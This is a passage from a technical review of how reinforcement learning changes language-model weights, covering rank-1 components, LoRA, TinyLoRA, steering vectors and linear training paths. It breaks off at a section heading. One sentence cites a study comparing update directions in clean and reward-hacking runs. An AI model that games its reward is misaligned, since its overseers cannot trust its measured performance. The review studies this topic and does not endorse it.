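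A more promising reconciliation is that an RL update can have very high leverage even when nearly all of it lies in flat directions. In a hypothetical model with a billion weights, whose outputs respond equally to 1,000 directions and not at all to the others, a random change has a millionth of its squared norm in the sensitive directions. An update with a leverage of 700 needs only 0.07% of its squared norm there, which leaves 99.93% in directions that don't affect the outputs. In this sense RL does move mostly through flat directions, but less than a random change does. The finding that RL updates lie mostly outside the principal directions had the same problem, because chance predicts that too.

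For weight changes of equal size, SFT altered the outputs no more than RL did. SFT changes the outputs more in total because it moves the weights much further. The difference can therefore be explained without assuming, as Zhu and colleagues do, that SFT moves the weights in high-curvature directions, to which the outputs are especially sensitive, while RL avoids them.

Principal weights look like a poor stand-in for sensitive ones. They are individual entries of a matrix, and the sign-flip comparison shows that individual entries account for almost none of an RL update's leverage. We would therefore learn little about whether an update as a whole is sensitive from the fact that it avoids them. The stand-in looks even worse given the evidence that the smallest weights are more sensitive than average, at least in the 0.5-billion-weight model.

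Principal directions may be a better guide than principal weights to how much a weight change alters the outputs. Yang and colleagues describe these directions only as a structural proxy, but changes along them were unusually harmful in their rescaling experiment. If the outputs are especially sensitive to such changes, the small part of an RL update that lies along these directions could account for some of the update's effect.

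To settle whether RL avoids sensitive directions, one could take SFT and RL updates from the same starting model, split each into the part along the top principal directions and the rest, and compute the leverage of each part on the model's own answers. Random changes confined to the same two sets of directions would serve as baselines. If random changes along the principal directions move the outputs no more than other random changes, principal directions are not a valid stand-in for sensitive ones. If they move the outputs much more, and the RL update has less of its norm there than chance predicts, then RL does avoid one set of sensitive directions, and its leverage must come from others that the singular values do not reveal. The measurement would now take little compute, since one pass over Shiromani's texts takes about a minute for a 7-billion-weight model on a single H200 GPU.

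## The leading direction of an update and what it carries

A small part of an RL update might be enough to produce the trained behaviour, since an update can have high leverage even if nearly all of it has no effect on the outputs. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by keeping only the rank-1 component of each matrix's update, scaling it up and adding it to the starting model. This recovered about 99% of the trained model's reasoning performance, which seems surprising because the updates are almost full-rank. How much the result shows depends on the scaling and on what the 99% refers to.

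### Keeping one direction per matrix

For each weight matrix, Cai and colleagues computed the SVD of the update, kept σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ and multiplied it by

α = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ‖ = ‖ΔW‖ / σ₁

so that it had the same norm as the full update. They call this the L2 norm, which for a matrix often means the largest singular value. On that reading α would always be 1, so they presumably mean the Frobenius norm, which Ye and colleagues specify when they use the same procedure.

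Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion weights, and they came from the Qwen, Llama and GLM families. The RL algorithms for reasoning were PPO, GRPO, DAPO, RLOO and Dr. GRPO. The tests covered mathematics (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, Minerva and GSM8K) and graduate-level science (GPQA). On average, the rank-1 models reached 99.17% of the trained models' performance. Cai and colleagues count ten training algorithms, but their list includes SFT, two kinds of distillation and DPO, for which the procedure worked much less well.

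The rank-1 model was slightly worse than the full one early in training but caught up at later checkpoints. The leading direction also grew in a nearly straight line, which the acceleration method AlphaRL uses to skip training steps. A rank-1 model also came close to the full one outside mathematics. After Qwen3-4B-Base learned Kuhn poker, a very simple card game, by playing against itself, it won 65% of games against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and its rank-1 version won 62%.

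### A ratio to the trained model's score

The 99% is a relative accuracy, the rank-1 model's accuracy divided by the trained model's. A model that has learned nothing can score well on this measure. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, found that Qwen3-8B-Base solved 73.9% of the problems in the MATH benchmark before RL and 88.5% after. The untrained model therefore already has a relative accuracy of 83.5%. A more informative measure is the share of the gain:

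(rank-1 score − starting score) / (trained score − starting score)

With these scores, a relative accuracy of 99% means 94% of the gain, and 90% means only 39%. So the headline result is probably not far off on average, but a relative accuracy a few points lower would still look high despite a large loss of the gain.

The poker result mostly avoids this problem. The model was winning only 3% of games when training was 5% complete, so the rank-1 version kept about 95% of what the model gained from then on.

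### Why the result depends on the stretch

Suppose an update has a top singular value of 3 and 1,000 other singular values of 0.3 each. Its squared norm is 3² + 1,000 × 0.3² = 99, and the top part contributes 9 of that, or about 9%. To match the norm of the full update, the top part must be multiplied by √(99/9), or about 3.3.

This update has rank 1,001 and an effective rank of 990 at the 99% threshold, yet its leading direction is ten times as strong as any other. The claims "the update is full-rank" and "rank 1 suffices" can both be true, because rank is the number of directions in the update, while the experiment tests the effect of enlarging one of them.

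The size of the leading part also depends on how it is measured. In this example it has 30% of the norm, 9% of the squared norm and 1% of the sum of the singular values. Cai and colleagues report the share of the norm. Chen, Qian and colleagues report the share of the sum of the singular values in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026).

Because the leading part is stretched, recovering the full gain shows that the leading direction is useful, but not that the other directions contributed nothing. For small changes, the improvement from an update is roughly the sum of the improvements from its components. If the leading part of the example supplied 30% of the gain and the other thousand parts supplied 70%, stretching the leading part 3.3 times would bring the gain back to about 100%. For one DAPO model, Cai and colleagues found that the leading parts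 had 19.3% of the norm on average, which implies a stretch of about 5.2. With that stretch, the leading parts would recover the full gain even if they had originally supplied only about a fifth of it.

Two of their further tests fit this reading. In one, they varied the size of the stretched component. Performance rose quickly with size and peaked at about 0.7 times the norm of the full update. If matching that norm again meant stretching the component about 5.2 times, the best size was still 3.6 times its size after training. In the other, they tried the update's singular components one at a time. The leading one worked best, but several others with large singular values also improved reasoning substantially. The gain therefore seems to be spread over several directions, and enlarging one of them can make up for leaving out the rest.

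### The contrast with SFT and distillation

Cai and colleagues compare five methods on MATH-500 and conclude that rank-1 dominance is distinctive of RL. "Distillation" here means training on a stronger model's written answers. The stretch is one divided by the leading part's share of the norm.

| Method | Average update norm | Leading part's share of the norm | Implied stretch | Relative accuracy, leading part | Relative accuracy, top 1% of directions |
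|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.01 | 19.3% | 5.2 | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 8.8 | 62.3% | 71.5% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 9.6 | 56.4% | 64.5% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 13.0 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 7.9 | 1.5% | 2.5% |

They attribute the pattern to two features of RL: it trains on the model's own answers, and it limits how far the model can drift. But relative accuracy also falls in exactly the order in which the update norm rises. The SFT update is about a thousand times as large as the DAPO update, and the procedure puts all of that norm into one direction per matrix, making that direction about 13 times as strong as it was after training.

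By the stated definition, a relative accuracy of 2.5% means the model solves at most 2.5% of the problems. The SFT run started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which can solve most MATH problems without further training. The stretched component therefore badly damaged the model, so the result is weak evidence about whether SFT's leading direction carries useful learning at its original size. A fairer test would leave that component unstretched, or shrink it to the norm of the RL update.

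Some of the figures also need replication. Keeping the strongest 90% of SFT's directions gave a relative accuracy of only 46.8%. The discarded 10% are the weakest directions, so they hold at most 10% of the squared norm, and the stretch is at most about 5%. It would be surprising if such a small edit halved the model's accuracy. The DAPO model scored 100.00% at all eight ranks tested, which is unusual for scores based on sampled answers.

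### Keeping more directions without stretching them

Stronger evidence that RL's useful changes are concentrated comes from an experiment without any stretch. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, kept the strongest directions of each update at their original size. Their method, SAR, then projects the result onto the singular directions of the pretrained matrix. They looked for the smallest number of directions that roughly preserved the trained model's accuracy. The scores here are averages over AIME 2024 and AIME 2025:

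| RL model | Directions kept | Before RL | After RL | Edited model | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 1% | 27.8 | 34.9 | 34.6 | 95% |
| POLARIS, 4B | 10% | 68.0 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 79% |
| OLMo-3.1-Think, 32B | 1% | 72.7 | 77.7 | 77.0 | 87% |
| OLMo-3-RL-Zero, 7B | 30% | 20.8 | 43.5 | 42.8 | 97% |

The choice of measure also matters for POLARIS, whose relative accuracy is almost 98% but whose share of the gain is only 79%.

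The projection probably has little effect on these averages. If it kept only the top 1% of the pretrained directions, the projected update for DeepScaleR would need about 15 × 15 numbers per matrix, or fewer than 50,000 in total. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report 9 million, so the projection evidently uses far more of the pretrained directions, and projecting a square matrix onto a complete set of directions leaves it unchanged. They also tested the 32-billion-weight model with only the strongest 1% of directions, about 50 per matrix, and with neither a projection nor a stretch. It scored 75.5 on AIME 2025, compared with 75.8 for full RL and 70.8 before RL, so those directions kept about 95% of the gain.

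One per cent is not always enough. OLMo-3-RL-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, needed 30%. JustRL, which was trained for more than 4,000 RL steps, fell from about 52% to 43% on AIME 2024 after the edit. Updates from RL on code also compressed poorly when training started from a base model, but well when it followed SFT on code. Zhang, Yu and colleagues interpret the failures as cases where RL taught the model something new instead of recombining what it already knew. Alternatively, longer or more demanding training may use more directions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also report that PPO-style training compresses less well, although Cai and colleagues include a PPO model among their successes. The stretch, which only one of the two groups used, may account for the difference.

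### How far the leading direction stands out

The singular values of real updates are much less lopsided than those in the worked example. Ye and colleagues describe the typical pattern as one large singular value followed by a long, slowly declining tail. For one RL model, Qwen2.5-7B-R1, they list 20 update matrices in which the second singular value is at most 70% of the first, with a range of 42% to 69%. If the list is complete, the second value is more than 70% of the first in about 90% of the model's 196 update matrices. When the two values are this close, a small amount of noise can rotate the leading direction considerably, by the same theorem that bounds the rotation of principal directions.

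The largest singular value is still greater than noise would produce. In the DAPO model it is 19.3% of the norm, about six times the 3% (2/√4,096) expected in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of independent random entries. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) similarly reports that in the middle-to-late layers of models that process images, the singular values of RL updates fall off faster than those of the training stage used for comparison. Part of the long tail may come from AdamW. In the optimizer comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues, AdamW raised the effective rank of updates without improving accuracy.

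Chen and colleagues found that the leading direction's share grows early in training, and grows further when the model trains with LoRA. The increase with LoRA is partly automatic, because a LoRA update of rank r has at most r nonzero singular values, so the largest must make up at least 1/r of their sum. They find it unclear why one direction is enough. The direction may depend on what the model is learning. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares leading directions in clean and reward-hacking runs.

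Ye and colleagues trace the leading direction to the rank-1 gradients of single tokens, but these add up to one dominant direction only if something makes them alike. One candidate is a component that all the layer's inputs share. If x̄ is the average input, the gradient for one step splits into

Σ Â·δxᵀ = (Σ Â·δ)·x̄ᵀ + Σ Â·δ·(x − x̄)ᵀ

The first term has rank 1 however many tokens the batch contains, so it could produce a strong leading direction, with the second term as the tail. But the same split holds for SFT, where every coefficient is 1. In GRPO, the advantages in a group add up to zero, so with answers of equal length, any part of δ that all tokens share cancels out of the first term, leaving the difference between good and bad answers. This explanation of the observed directions needs to be tested empirically, and a simple first test would be to measure how closely v₁ matches the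 average input.

Wei and colleagues also report that "rank-1" updates suffice, but they use the term for the path an update takes over training, not for the update matrix itself. They flatten each matrix's update into one long vector, stack the vectors from successive checkpoints, and keep the strongest direction of that stack. If training moved a matrix steadily along a fixed full-rank matrix D, so that the update after t steps was tD, the path would have rank 1 in their sense while every update had full rank. Their result concerns how straight the path is, so it can't confirm that one input direction and one output direction per matrix are enough.

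### Replacing the update every ten steps

Ye and colleagues studied what happens when a model has to learn through the leading components of its update. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines a few given numbers to reach a target. Every 10 steps, they computed the SVD of each weight matrix's total update so far, kept only the rank-1 component, added it to the original weights and continued training from there. They did the same with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

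This periodic rank-1 substitution clearly lowered the training reward but hardly lowered test accuracy. They call this pattern implicit reward overfitting, meaning that in ordinary GRPO the weaker components raise the reward on the training problems without making the model better at new ones.

The result suggests that the model can learn these tasks while repeatedly losing most of its update, but the evidence for overfitting is weaker. Overfitting is a gap in performance between training and test problems scored the same way, whereas this experiment compares average reward during training with accuracy on a separate test set. Each substitution also discards part of what the model learned in the previous ten steps, so the reward may fall right afterwards and recover before the next substitution. That would lower the average training reward even if checkpoints late in each cycle did well on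 the test. Scoring both models on fixed sets of training and test problems with identical sampling settings could distinguish these explanations.

### What the leading and weaker components carry

The leading components may only have to carry a small change in behaviour. Cai and colleagues took the first 20 tokens of a rank-1 model's answers, roughly the first sentence, and let the base model continue from there. The base model then performed nearly as well as the fully trained model. In one example, the trained and rank-1 models open a geometry answer with the same words, beginning with "Alright", while the base model opens differently. If much of the gain comes from starting an answer the right way, it is less surprising that one direction per matrix can produce it.

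The leading components do not reproduce everything else about the trained model. Ye and colleagues extracted them once, after training, from five models and tested abilities other than mathematics. IF-Eval measures how well a model follows instructions, MMLU and MMLU-Pro measure knowledge, and SafetyBench consists of questions about safety. Each cell gives the score of the trained model and then of its rank-1 version:

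| Model | IF-Eval | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 → 74.6 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 52.9 → 49.6 | 77.4 → 73.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7 → 31.6 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 60.1 → 57.2 | 82.3 → 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4 → 46.7 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 68.3 → 64.5 | 86.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 52.0 → 55.0 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 62.4 → 58.9 | 54.9 → 51.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 60.9 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 67.8 | 35.4 → 41.9 | 45.2 → 66.1 |

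In the four Qwen-based models, 15 of the 16 scores fell, by 2.6 to 7.2 points. The Llama model, however, scored higher on everything except instruction-following. SafetyBench scores also dropped under periodic substitution.

Ye and colleagues' results cast doubt on their inference that the weaker components prevent forgetting by preserving the model's other abilities. The untouched Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the starting point of Qwen2.5-7B-R1, has none of these components, yet it scored 78.7 on IF-Eval, 74.6 on MMLU and 78.3 on SafetyBench, slightly higher than the RL model on each. A model evidently doesn't need the weaker components to keep these abilities. The rank-1 version did worse than both models, so the damage must come from the stretched leading component on its own.

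In the full update, the weaker components might still offset some of the harm that the leading one does, or the leading one might do little harm until it is enlarged several times. Testing the leading component alone at its original size would distinguish these cases. On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, RL had raised the score from 45.0 to 52.9, and the rank-1 version kept 58% of that gain. The weaker components may therefore have contributed something to the full update's gain that the enlarged leading component couldn't replace.

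Ye and colleagues explain the Llama exception by noting that this model went through SFT, then GRPO, then more SFT on distilled reasoning, so its leading direction mixes several kinds of learning. A simpler explanation is that this training had damaged the model's knowledge and safety, and discarding most of the update's directions undid some of the damage. Scores for the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would help decide between these explanations, but the table doesn't include them. The case also shows that stretching the leading part of an update that comes partly from SFT doesn't always wreck the model, although it did in the MATH-500 comparison.

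### Rotating an update without changing its singular values

All the edits so far change how an update's strength is spread over directions. To test how much the directions themselves matter, one can replace ΔW with QΔWR, where Q and R are random rotations. This changes the update's input and output directions but preserves every singular value, and therefore the norm, the rank and the leading part's share.

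For the predicted KL, one can work out the average result in advance. Averaged over all rotations, the product of two different entries of QΔWR is zero, and each entry's square is ‖ΔW‖²/(mn), where m and n are the numbers of rows and columns. The average of ΔᵀFΔ is then

(‖ΔW‖²/(mn)) · (sum of Fᵢᵢ over the matrix)

which is the same as for random noise of equal norm. The singular values have dropped out, so on average a rotated update has a leverage of 1 within its matrix, whatever its spectrum. The high leverage of RL updates must therefore depend on their orientation. The sign-flip test by Shiromani could not establish this by itself, because flipping signs at random also changes the singular values. Flipping the signs in an all-ones matrix, for example, usually turns a rank-1 matrix into one of full rank.

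A full rotation usually leaves an update with almost no effect, so rotating only one side would be more informative. For example, if the model kept its gain when only the input directions were rotated, the gain would depend mostly on the output directions.

In a related control on DeepScaleR, Zhang, Yu and colleagues replaced the pretrained singular directions with a random basis. The model scored 36.7 on AIME 2024, compared with 40.2 with the pretrained directions and 31.7 before RL. Projecting an update onto random directions can also delete part of it, so this control doesn't isolate the effect of rotation. In a second control, they wrote the edited update in the pretrained singular directions and kept only the diagonal, which rescales those directions without mixing them. The score was 30.7, so the gain disappeared. Keeping only the off-diagonal part gave 38.5. Qi and colleagues also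 found that most of the benefit of training survives without the diagonal.

The test by Cai and colleagues of one component at a time comes closer to isolating the effect of direction. If they scaled every component to the same norm, as they did the leading one, each edit had a single nonzero singular value of the same size, and the edits differed only in direction. Performance declined from the components that were strongest in the original update to the weakest, so in that case the directions that training had used most helped reasoning most, even at equal strength.

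## RL with very few trainable numbers

Keeping only the leading direction of a finished update can preserve much of RL's gain, but that test requires training every weight first and then scaling the direction up several-fold. A cleaner test limits the update from the start, so training must find both its direction and its size within that limit. Researchers have used this approach to cut the number of trained values from billions to a few million, and then to 13 or even one.

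### Rank-1 LoRA

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

where α is a constant, B has r columns and A has r rows. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A a single row aᵀ. The addition computes one number from the layer's input, aᵀx, and adds that multiple of b to the output. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but a and b together have only 8,192 entries. For all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, rank 1 comes to about 3 million trainable numbers.

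*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and others, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) compared LoRA at different ranks with full training. In RL, even rank 1 matched full training on two sets of mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B. On a larger and harder set with Qwen3-8B-Base, LoRA runs of different ranks followed almost the same learning curve as full training. But in SFT, low ranks fell behind once the training set was large enough.

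To match full training, LoRA needed about ten times the learning rate and had to be applied to the multi-layer perceptrons. The researchers searched for the best learning rate in every condition, which may explain why they found a match where others find a gap. In the 1.5-billion-weight run by Yin and colleagues, for example, LoRA finished 2.4 points below full training. *Tina*, however, reports that LoRA with RL made a model of that size competitive with other RL models built on the same base.

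### How many bits a reward provides

Schulman and colleagues expected low ranks to suffice because of an information argument. The policy gradient from one answer is G = S·Â, where S is the gradient of the answer's log-probability and Â its advantage. The current model and the sampled answer determine S, whatever the reward function R may be. Information about R can therefore reach the weights only through Â, which gives

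I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Â) ≤ log₂ k

Here, I is the number of bits that G reveals about R, H is the entropy of the advantage, and k is the number of values the advantage can take. With a pass-or-fail reward, the limit is about one bit per answer. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each can therefore provide at most about 320,000 bits, while rank-1 LoRA has 3 million trainable numbers to store them in. SFT provides roughly one bit per token, so a single long answer can provide thousands of bits.

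The true amount of information is often far below this bound. A model that solves 3% of its training problems gets at most 0.19 bits per answer, and a model that solves none gets zero bits. The bound also does not count the noise in an update, which comes from the particular answers the model sampled.

Knowing the limit on how much there is to learn is not enough to identify which directions in weight space can hold it. In RL on mathematics, Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA did worse when applied only to the attention matrices than when applied only to the perceptrons. Yet even at rank 1, LoRA on the attention matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 850,000 trainable numbers, more than enough to hold 320,000 bits. PiSSA collapsed in a long RL run where LoRA did not, although the two methods have the same number of trainable numbers at the same rank.

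### Choosing the directions in advance

*GeoRA* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tries to choose directions that suit RL. It starts from the claim by Zhu and colleagues that RL favours small weights and avoids principal ones. The method chooses the directions using the pretrained matrix, without measuring an RL update. It keeps an entry of the matrix if it is among the 20% with the smallest absolute values, or among the 20% that are smallest in a low-rank reconstruction of the matrix, and sets the others to zero. The top singular components of this masked matrix become the starting values of B and A, and the rest of the original matrix stays frozen.

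Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on mathematics with GRPO, using rank 16 for every adapter. Averaged over four mathematics tests, GeoRA scored 34.0, full training 33.8, PiSSA 32.3 and LoRA 31.4, compared with 26.5 before training. GeoRA did worse when it started from random or weak components of the masked matrix than when it started from the strongest. So the choice of directions seems to matter even when the number of trainable values is fixed, although two of the four tests have only 30 problems each.

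It is less clear that GeoRA works by avoiding the principal directions, because a matrix's small entries can be part of those directions, as in the earlier example with rows (10, 1) and (10, 1).

Zhang, Shi and colleagues also report that GeoRA harms other abilities less than full training does. But for both models they used, the scores after full training on three tests (coding, science and general knowledge) match the untrained model's scores to two decimal places. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison on those tests is not usable.

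### Thirteen numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes each matrix to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

where UΣVᵀ is the top-r part of W, the same part that PiSSA starts from. The P matrices are random, r by r, and fixed. Training adjusts only the u numbers in v, and several matrices can share the same v. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 matrices, so with u = 1 and about 15 matrices to a group, there are 13 trainable numbers. Each one sets the strength of a fixed random change to its group.

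With r = 2, training 13 numbers with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. SFT with similar numbers of trainable values reached 83% and 84%. The 13 numbers take up 208 bits in bf16. The training run used about 90,000 answers, so the bound of one bit per answer allows about 90,000 bits, more than 400 times the storage this update needed.

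The improvement on GSM8K is probably much smaller than it looks. When Morris and colleagues trained on harder problems, they compared the results with published scores for the same untrained model, and those put it at 88.2% on GSM8K:

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 54.6 |
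| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 |

By these figures, 13 numbers recover 66% of the average gain and 196 recover 87%. But even this baseline may be too low. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested the untrained model with their own prompts and grading. It scored 91.7% on GSM8K, 75.4% on MATH-500 and an average of 51.4% on the same six tests, slightly above the average after training 13 numbers. Much of the apparent gain could therefore come from answer formatting or prompting. Morris and colleagues themselves suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training only has to change its style, for instance by making answers longer.

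Recovering a given share of the gain from full training takes more trainable numbers when that gain is larger. Full training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 37.2 to 59.5 on the same six tests. Training 196 numbers recovered 29% of this gain, 392 recovered 70%, and 100,352 recovered 80%.

TinyLoRA trains only within the top two principal directions of each matrix and still works, which suggests that RL doesn't have to avoid these directions. But in the GCPO experiments, training only in the principal directions made the model worse, so whether this works may depend on the model, the task or the scaling.

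TinyLoRA's success shows that a very small update can be enough, but ordinary training does not have to change the weights in the same way. TinyLoRA can change a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix along only 4 of its 16.8 million dimensions. If a full update is spread evenly over the pretrained directions, as Yin and colleagues found in one run, only about one part in four million of its squared norm lies in those 4 dimensions.

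### What a tiny update guarantees

A small enough update cannot overfit badly. Thirteen bf16 numbers can take at most 2²⁰⁸ combinations of values, and if the n training problems are a fair sample, then with 95% probability every one of the resulting models satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(208·ln 2 + ln 20)/(2n)]

This assumes that each model gives one fixed answer per problem. With the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, the last term is 0.099, so accuracy on new problems can be at most about 10 percentage points below accuracy on the training problems. For rank-1 LoRA the same term is far above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to obtain guarantees of this kind. The simple version above fails if the model saw the training problems during pretraining, because they are then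 no longer a fair sample. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility for Qwen.

### Results on other model families

The smallest updates work much better on Qwen than on other models. Morris and colleagues found that Llama barely improved with fewer than five trainable numbers. Kulkarni and colleagues then ran TinyLoRA with GRPO on ten models, with all the matrices sharing one v. On the base model Qwen2.5-7B, training 4 numbers raised MATH-500 accuracy by 6.9 points, training 256 raised it by 16.9, and rank-32 LoRA raised it by 28.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, training 4 or fewer numbers changed accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K by at most 1.9 points.

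The other models evidently got enough reward to learn from, even though Llama solved only about 3% of its training problems. Rank-32 LoRA raised Llama's and Mistral's GSM8K scores by about 19 points with the same training problems. The few random directions available to TinyLoRA apparently did not include a useful one.

GRPO can also do poorly with very few trainable numbers because it misses values that would work better. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced it with Bayesian optimization, which tries values for the numbers, measures how many problems the model solves, and uses a statistical model of the results to choose the next values. On Qwen2.5-7B with two trainable numbers, this gained 7.1 points on MATH-500, while GRPO gained 2.2 in the same subspaces.

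These gains are for randomly sampled answers. With 1 to 4 numbers, Bayesian optimization raised Qwen2.5-7B's sampled accuracy on GSM8K by 5.8 to 9.8 points. When the trained models chose the most likely token at every step, their accuracy did not rise on GSM8K and rose by only about 2 points on MATH-500. Much of the benefit seems to come from making sampled answers more like the ones that were already most likely before training.

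### Adding a fixed vector to each layer

A weight update changes a layer's output by ΔW·x. One can split this into ΔW·x̄, where x̄ is the average input, and a remainder that varies from token to token. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, tested how much of RL's gain a constant change can reproduce. They froze the model and added a trained vector δ to the output h of each chosen block:

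h′ = h + δ

The vector is the same for every token and every prompt. The Qwen3-4B experiment used 16 blocks with 2,560 numbers each, or 40,960 in total.

These vectors were trained to imitate a separate copy of the model that had already been trained with RL. They recovered more than 85% of the RL gain on most of the tasks, which covered mathematics, science, code and instruction following. A very simple change can therefore represent most of what RL achieved. RL might not find that change by itself, though, because it gives only one reward per answer, while the trained copy gives feedback on every token.

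Fixed vectors worked much worse when the model they imitated had not been produced by RL, and some runs collapsed. They also worked poorly in blocks near the output, where Cai and colleagues improved the results by letting the vector's strength depend on the token. A control with the same number of parameters but a constant strength did not help, so the form of the intervention can matter more than its number of parameters.

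To test whether the learned direction was unique, researchers trained further vectors at right angles to all the earlier ones. On a science test with a 1.5-billion-weight model, the first set of vectors reached 67.5% and the eighth still reached 62.0%, each used alone. Several different directions can evidently support the same behaviour.

### Consistency and transfer between tasks

Within one task, the vectors were broadly similar whether the RL model had been trained in full or with LoRA, and whether the imitation used the student's answers or the RL model's. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that RL models do not share directions in their weights, because different weight changes can have similar effects on a layer's output. But all the comparisons start from the same base model, so they do not show that different base models share these directions.

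Cai and colleagues also used RL to train separate models on physics, chemistry, materials science and biology. For six pairs of subjects, they measured how much training on the first subject helped on the second, as a share of the gain from training on the second directly. The alignment of the two subjects' vectors accounted for 91% of the variance in this share.

Six pairs from four subjects is a small sample, and the pairs are not independent. Alignment is also symmetric, so it cannot predict whether physics helps chemistry more than the reverse. Testing the other six of the twelve ordered pairs would show how much transfer depends on its direction.

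### Stabilising RL through the activations

The vectors mostly avoided the directions in which the model's activations normally vary most. In each layer, Cai and colleagues found only 1% to 2% of the vectors' squared length in the top 10% of directions, compared with 10% for a random vector. This is better evidence of avoidance than most of the weight measurements, because it compares the result with chance. But it concerns the principal directions of the activations, which may differ from those of the weight matrices.

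They then measured the same share during ordinary RL, for the difference between the activations of the model in training and those of the base model on the same text. In runs that collapsed, the share became erratic before the score fell, and it kept rising as the collapse went on. Their method, Alpha-Stabler, watches for a sustained rise in a layer and then removes the principal part of the gradient flowing back through it:

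G′ = G − G·UUᵀ

Each row of G is the gradient for one token's activations, and the columns of U are the principal directions. Training remained stable for 2,000 steps with this correction, but eventually collapsed without it at every learning rate tested.

Removing the gradient along random, middle or weak directions helped little, and clipping the whole gradient also did worse than removing it along the principal directions. The principal directions are therefore probably involved in the collapse. However, the gradient may have much more of its norm along these directions than along random ones, so the controls do not fully separate the effect of direction from that of size. A fairer comparison would remove the same amount of gradient norm in each case.

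## The path of training, and extending, thinning or merging an update

If a few trainable numbers can reproduce much of RL's gain, the later part of a long training run may be predictable from its early steps. Several groups tested this by saving the weights many times during a run and checking whether they move in a straight line. If they do, one could train for a short time and calculate the later weights. Methods that thin out a finished update or combine several models use similar arithmetic.

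### Testing for a straight path

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a line to each weight's value as a function of the training step. They measured the fit with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

which is 1 for a perfect line and 0 when the best line is flat. They examined twelve RL runs on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The median R² ranged from 0.73 to 0.87, and 70% to 82% of the weights in each run scored above 0.7. The log-probabilities of individual tokens, in a fixed set of answers that the starting model had written, followed lines about as closely.

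The right baseline for these figures is an R² of about 0.44, not zero. That is the average for a weight that moves up or down at random at every step, with no trend, because a random path usually ends some way from where it started. The SFT run that Wang and colleagues used for comparison had a median R² of 0.43, so its weights may have had no steady trend. But that run used a different model, different data and a learning rate 1,000 times as high as most of the RL runs, so it is weak evidence about SFT in general.

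The RL figures are well above the random level, although rounding may have raised them. Wang and colleagues left out weights that never changed. If the saved weights were in bf16, this removes weights that moved only slightly around their starting values and keeps those that moved far enough in one direction to round to a different value. In addition, a stored weight that jumps once, halfway through the run, has an R² of 0.75.

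The path can be fairly straight even though successive RL gradients are almost unrelated, because steady drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random movement grows with the square root of that number. If each step has 0.03 units of drift and 1 unit of noise, the drift adds up to 3 units after 100 steps and the noise to 10. After 2,500 steps, the drift is 75 units and the noise is 50. Wang and colleagues report a correlation below 0.03 between single gradients and the main direction of the update, which is consistent with this explanation.

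The path stayed straight when they raised the learning rate tenfold, replaced AdamW with SGD, or started RL from a base model, which ruled out some explanations. They argue that noisy rewards cause the straightness, because noise hides rare patterns and leaves only the most common ones to learn. To test this, they made SFT noisier by flipping the sign of the loss on random tokens. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell as they added more noise. But flipping a share q of the signs also multiplies the average gradient by 1 − 2q. This slows learning, which could by itself make the path straighter.

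They also prove that the GRPO gradient stays close to a fixed direction, the average gradient of the answers that were correct at the start of training. The proof assumes that the gradient of each answer's log-probability hardly changes during training, which nearly implies a straight path by itself.

### One coefficient per matrix

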